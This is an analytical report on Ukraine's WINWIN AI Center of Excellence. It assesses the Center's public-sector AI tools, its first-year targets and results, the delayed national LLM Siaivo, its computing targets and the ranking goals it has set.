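The Center's own page has a much broader list of 11 focus areas: GovTech, DefenceTech, AgroTech, MedTech, EnergyTech, BioTech, EdTech, AUV (driverless vehicles), GreenTech, SpaceTech and Secure Cyber Space. All but EnergyTech are WINWIN sectors. The four WINWIN sectors left out are AI itself, immersive technology, semiconductors and the "fluid economy", which was the one closest to ordinary business. The ministry seems to have copied most of the list from the strategy rather than chosen it for the Center.

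The product list is a better guide to the Center's priorities. In April 2026, the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine listed ten tools:

| Tool | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant on the Diia portal (Diia.AI) | provides state services through chat | done |
| Nadiia | answers questions about Diia services | done |
| Natalka | handles messages from partners connecting to Diia | done |
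| Registry assistant | automates record-keeping | done |
| Legislative drafting tool | drafts documents | pilot |
| HR assistant | writes job requirements, evaluates résumés | pilot |
| "I Have an Idea" | collects ideas and brings in the people concerned | pilot |
| European integration tool | analyzes documents and spreadsheets | in development |
| OKR assistant | helps teams set and review goals | in development |
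| Tools for Diia.Education | add AI to the state's online learning platform | in development |

Nine of the ten listed tools are for public administration and one is for education. None is for medicine, farming, energy or space. Defense tools may exist, but the ministry would not list them.

Some medical work goes through other channels. In November 2025 the ministry signed a memorandum with the health ministry, a Kyiv hospital and the British startup GutSee Health, according to the IT Ukraine Association's *WINWIN Summit 2025* (2025). They plan to test AI that selects viruses to fight antibiotic-resistant bacteria, an approach that could help soldiers with severe wounds.

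Starting with public administration makes sense for a small team. The ministry controls Diia, so the Center can add AI to it without persuading another ministry. Business is the most neglected of the launch priorities, and none of the ten tools would do much to increase AI use among enterprises. Only 4.6% of Ukrainian enterprises reported using AI in 2025, according to the English version of the draft AI strategy, and the target for 2030 is 75%.

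### How a project moves through the incubator

Diia.AI is the easiest project to follow through the incubator's steps, from a request, through development with a company and testing, to a public service. The idea came from the ministry. A Ukrainian IT company, Kitsoft, built the assistant on Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 model, according to D'Anieri (2026), in *The West can learn from Ukraine's AI future vision beyond the battlefield*. The ministry launched it on the Diia web portal in fall 2025 and promoted it with the example of an income certificate. A user types a request for one, and the assistant fills in the data and sends the document to the user's email and portal account.

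The ministry does not appear to have published how often the assistant made mistakes in testing before launch, or what standard it had to meet to go live. Without a published standard, the label "done" on the product page shows only that the ministry considers a tool finished.

It is also unclear how requests from outside the ministry reach the Center. "I Have an Idea", an internal platform for collecting suggestions, may be meant for this. If so, the incubator's first step was still being piloted 14 months after the launch.

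### First-year targets and results

The ministry published most of its first-year targets in *Launch of WINWIN AI Center of Excellence*. The fullest account of the results is the OECD's *AI Centre of Excellence under the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine* (2025), last updated on 26 November 2026. Ukraine's national contact point submitted this entry to the OECD's policy database, so it is closer to a government report than to an outside evaluation.

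| Target for the first year | Recorded result | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A mechanism for pilots and an AI incubator | both launched | yes |
| 16 pilots | work began on 16 prototypes | partly |
| Half of the pilots become MVPs (first usable versions) | "several" expected to advance; four tools done by April 2026 | no evidence that eight did |
| At least three products launched | four done by April 2026 | probably |
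| Technical infrastructure for national AI products | AI Factory opened in late summer 2026 | late |
| A national LLM for public services | public test version due in January 2027 | no |
| A technology strategy for adding AI to Diia, Mriia and AI Legal | still in preparation, according to the OECD entry | no |
| Defense | secret | unknown |

The Center did best on the target for finished products, which it probably met in the first year. This is uncertain because the product list dates from two months after that year ended, and Diia.AI is the only one of the four products with a launch date well inside the year.

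The ministry promised that the team would develop 16 pilots, but work began on 16 prototypes instead. A prototype can be much less developed than a pilot, which people try out. The product page lists only ten tools, seven of which had reached the pilot stage or gone further. Even if all seven counted as MVPs, the Center would have been one short of the eight it needed.

The OECD entry also reports more progress than the ministry's April page. It lists five "key solutions" as developed within a year: Diia.AI, an HR tool, the EU integration tool, a tool for examining documents and the ideas platform. On the ministry's page, only Diia.AI is done. The HR tool and the ideas platform are pilots, and the EU tool is still in development. In its anniversary post, the WINWIN AI Center of Excellence also listed among its plans the EU tool, which is supposed to analyze 30,000 EU legal acts.

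In its anniversary post, the Center claimed that AI had cut hiring time by 45% and document review from weeks to 72 hours. The HR assistant was still in a pilot two months later, so the hiring figure may come from a small number of vacancies. The product page lists 96 hours for drafting documents, and it isn't clear whether this is the same tool. The Center published no method for calculating either saving.

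The explanation for the missed infrastructure target is more convincing. The OECD entry attributes the miss to equipment deliveries delayed by worldwide demand, a problem that a new government team in a country at war could do little about. The LLM was delayed for other reasons.

Because the defense target is secret, the public can't tell how the Center did in one of its two main fields.

### Diia.AI, the LLM and the AI Factory in late 2026

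By February 2026, more than 200,000 people had tried Diia.AI, and a separate AI consultant for Diia support had helped more than a million. In her November column, Ferchuk wrote that Diia.AI had helped 3.7 million people in three months, but that figure may include people who only asked a support question. The draft strategy's baseline for 2026 is one state portal service available through an AI agent, while the support consultant covers more than 165 services. Most of the 3.7 million therefore probably got an answer rather than a completed service.

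The national LLM, called Siaivo ("radiance"), is not yet public. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine and Kyivstar agreed in June 2025 to create it, with a first version due by December. They then postponed it to late spring 2026, as Pylypiv reported in *"Сяйво" не зійшло за графіком* ("Siaivo did not rise on schedule"). In mid-June 2026 the ministry announced a closed test, apparently of a small trial model. By August it planned to finish a test version by the end of December and open it to the public in January 2027, according to Економічна правда's *Мінцифри планує відкрити публічний доступ до національної LLM "Сяйво"* ("The digital ministry plans to open public access to the national LLM 'Siaivo'"). Ferchuk repeated the January date in October. In November the ministry was still looking for volunteers to check scanned texts for the model, so the release may well be delayed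 again.

The AI Factory opened in late summer 2026. Ferchuk called it "our small data center" ("наш невеличкий датацентр") at an economic forum in Kyiv in October. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine now wants to hold a competition for investors to build a larger one in Ukraine. NV's *Ukraine's Digital Transformation Ministry to build major AI data center* (2026) also covers this plan. The original plan was to run the Diia assistant and an AI tutor for Mriia on the Factory, but the ministry does not appear to have announced which services have moved there. The ministry may also have to compete for investment, because in June the Ministry of Economy, Environment and Agriculture signed its own memorandum on sovereign AI infrastructure with Kyivstar and its parent company, VEON.

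It is not certain that Diia.AI will use the national LLM. In August the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine presented Siaivo as the future basis for Diia.AI, the Mriia assistant and tools for analyzing legislation. That same week, Ferchuk told Економічна правда that she did not think the model would be connected with Diia. She had been asked how people would access it, so she may have meant only that Siaivo would have its own website or app. If she meant more than that, Diia.AI could keep using Google's model even after Ukraine has its own.

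### The computing targets

Ukraine's national targets for AI computing power are surprisingly low. In the English version of its draft strategy, the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine set them at 0.1 petaflops in 2026, 10 in 2028 and 50 in 2030. A petaflops is a quadrillion calculations per second. The targets are for peak performance at FP16/BF16 precision, which stores each number in 16 bits.

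NVIDIA's specifications for one DGX B200, a server with eight AI chips, imply a peak of about 36 petaflops at this precision with sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a model. Without sparsity, the peak is about 18 petaflops. One such server would therefore exceed Ukraine's national target for 2028, and three would exceed the target for 2030.

The baseline is even stranger, at less than a twentieth of the computing power of one chip in that server. Ukraine's companies and universities very probably already have more than this combined. The ministry may have counted only certain state computers, or someone may have got the units wrong.

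Either way, the targets do not fit the draft's ambition to make Ukraine a regional hub for AI computing, with data centers tens of times larger than today's. They are also of little use for judging the AI Factory, because if it contains even one modern server of this type, the country has already met its 2028 target. The ministry should correct the figures or explain what they cover before the Cabinet adopts the strategy.

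### A place in the world's top three

The ministry's best-known goal is a place among the world's top three countries by 2030, but it has changed its description of what would be ranked:

- February 2025: integrating and using AI
- April 2025: AI development and integration in the public sector
- December 2025: AI adoption in the public sector
- February 2026: AI integration

A country could use AI very well in government while developing few models and having few businesses that use them. Ukraine has a much better chance in a ranking of AI use in public services alone.

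The English version of the draft strategy sets a softer goal of "leading positions" in using AI in the public sector and defense, plus a top-ten place for digital transformation in fields such as education and health care. It also names the rankings the government would use to judge progress, including the Government AI Readiness Index from the British consultancy Oxford Insights, the IMF's AI Preparedness Index, the European Commission's eGovernment Benchmark, and UN and World Bank measures of digital government.

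None of these measures quite what the ministry has promised. The Oxford and IMF indices measure readiness rather than use. The Commission's benchmark covers only European countries. The UN's indices measure online services and public participation, and Ukraine already ranked fifth in the world for online services and first for e-participation in 2024. No index listed ranks countries by their use of AI in defense, and much of the information needed to do so would be secret.

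Unless the ministry chooses one index in advance, it could claim success in 2030 by picking the most favorable one. Ukraine is still far from its goal on the AI indices. It ranked 62nd in the IMF's 2023 index and about 40th in Oxford's 2025 index.

The ministry has published two versions of Ukraine's Oxford Insights ranking. Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *+14 spots in a year* (2025) reports a rise of 14 places to 40th out of 195 countries. The later anniversary post reports a rise of 13 places, and the draft strategy reports a rise from 54th to 41st. Both versions start from 54th place, so they differ only by one position in 2025. 41st is the safer figure because the later documents agree with each other. Oxford Insights may have corrected its table, or the ministry may have counted a tie differently.

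Ukraine's rise in the index is weak evidence that the Center has been effective. The ministry's announcement highlighted scores of 99.63% for the digitalization of government services and 92.25% for legislation that meets international standards. Both depend on years of work on Diia and on the law, most of it before February 2025. Diia.AI had been running for at most a few months when the index came out. A country's rank also depends on what other governments do and on any changes in how the index is calculated. To estimate the Center's effect, one would need to know at least which parts of Ukraine's score rose and whether the Center had worked on them.

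### How people have received the results

The most favorable outside assessment comes from D'Anieri of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. He described Diia.AI as the first AI agent that a national government has used to provide simple bureaucratic services. He argued that Ukraine adopted AI both in government and in the war because it was short of people, and that the need for services will grow during reconstruction. Displaced people could get documents on their phones, and professionals abroad might be more willing to return if registering a business were easier.

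He advised Western governments to start with one narrow task, such as a single tax document, and to add safeguards for data. His argument for this approach is good, but he gave no figures on errors, costs or user satisfaction, so we can't tell from it whether Diia.AI works well. He also expected privacy and security concerns to "surely crop up" if Ukraine kept launching AI products so quickly.

Diia.AI raises a real privacy question because it has to handle personal data to issue income certificates, and it initially used a foreign company's model. When Kyslyi called for data to stay in Ukraine, he was arguing for building Ukrainian infrastructure, not describing what happens to Diia.AI's data now.

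In Ukraine, the clearest criticism has been about the LLM. Pylypiv compared the ministry's promises with the results and concluded that the project was harder than it had first looked. He noted that in March, when Ukrainians chose the name Siaivo in a vote on Diia, the deputy minister Valeriia Koval was still promising an open test by the end of spring. Participants in the project told him that this had never been realistic, because they had to practice on a small model before paying for the longer and more expensive training of a large one. Andrii Zhelezniak, who manages the work at Kyivstar, said the small model let the team rehearse training, testing and evaluation. This approach is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the ministry announced dates that the plan could not meet.

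The main objection to the LLM is that Ukraine may not need its own model. Cost is less of a concern than for most state projects, because Kyivstar is paying for the development. In August the Center and a group of researchers launched a public ranking of how well language models handle Ukrainian. According to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, the early leaders included Google's Gemma 4, the MamayLM models from the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, and Lapa, which Ukrainian developers built. All are open models that the state could use today. To justify the wait, Siaivo will have to outperform them at something useful, perhaps Ukrainian law or history. The Center deserves credit for publishing a ranking in which its own model could do badly.

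Supporters can answer that the work has value even if the model does not come first. The team is collecting texts from about 90 institutions, and the ministry plans to release the datasets for anyone to use. A committee of more than 70 experts will also check Siaivo's language, knowledge of culture and history, ethics and technical quality. Kyslyi has been fairly restrained about the benefits. When asked whether a Ukrainian model would get rid of the stock phrases typical of AI writing, he said it would help but not solve the problem.

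Public opinion is cautious. In a September 2025 survey by the polling company Active Group, about 40% of Ukrainians expected AI to improve public administration, according to the draft strategy. People worried about surveillance and losing jobs, and many opposed AI in the courts. They were more favorable to using AI to fight corruption or make government more transparent. Five months after the survey, the Center nevertheless announced that AI would help court employees process cases faster, which is less sensitive than letting AI decide cases but close to the use people liked least.

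The survey was about AI in government generally and came too early to measure opinions of the Center's products. The ministry plans to track trust, but it has made its target easier to meet. In the English version of the draft, the target was for 75% of the public to trust government decisions based on AI by 2028. The June target covers only users of state services, which leaves out people who avoid those services because they don't trust them.
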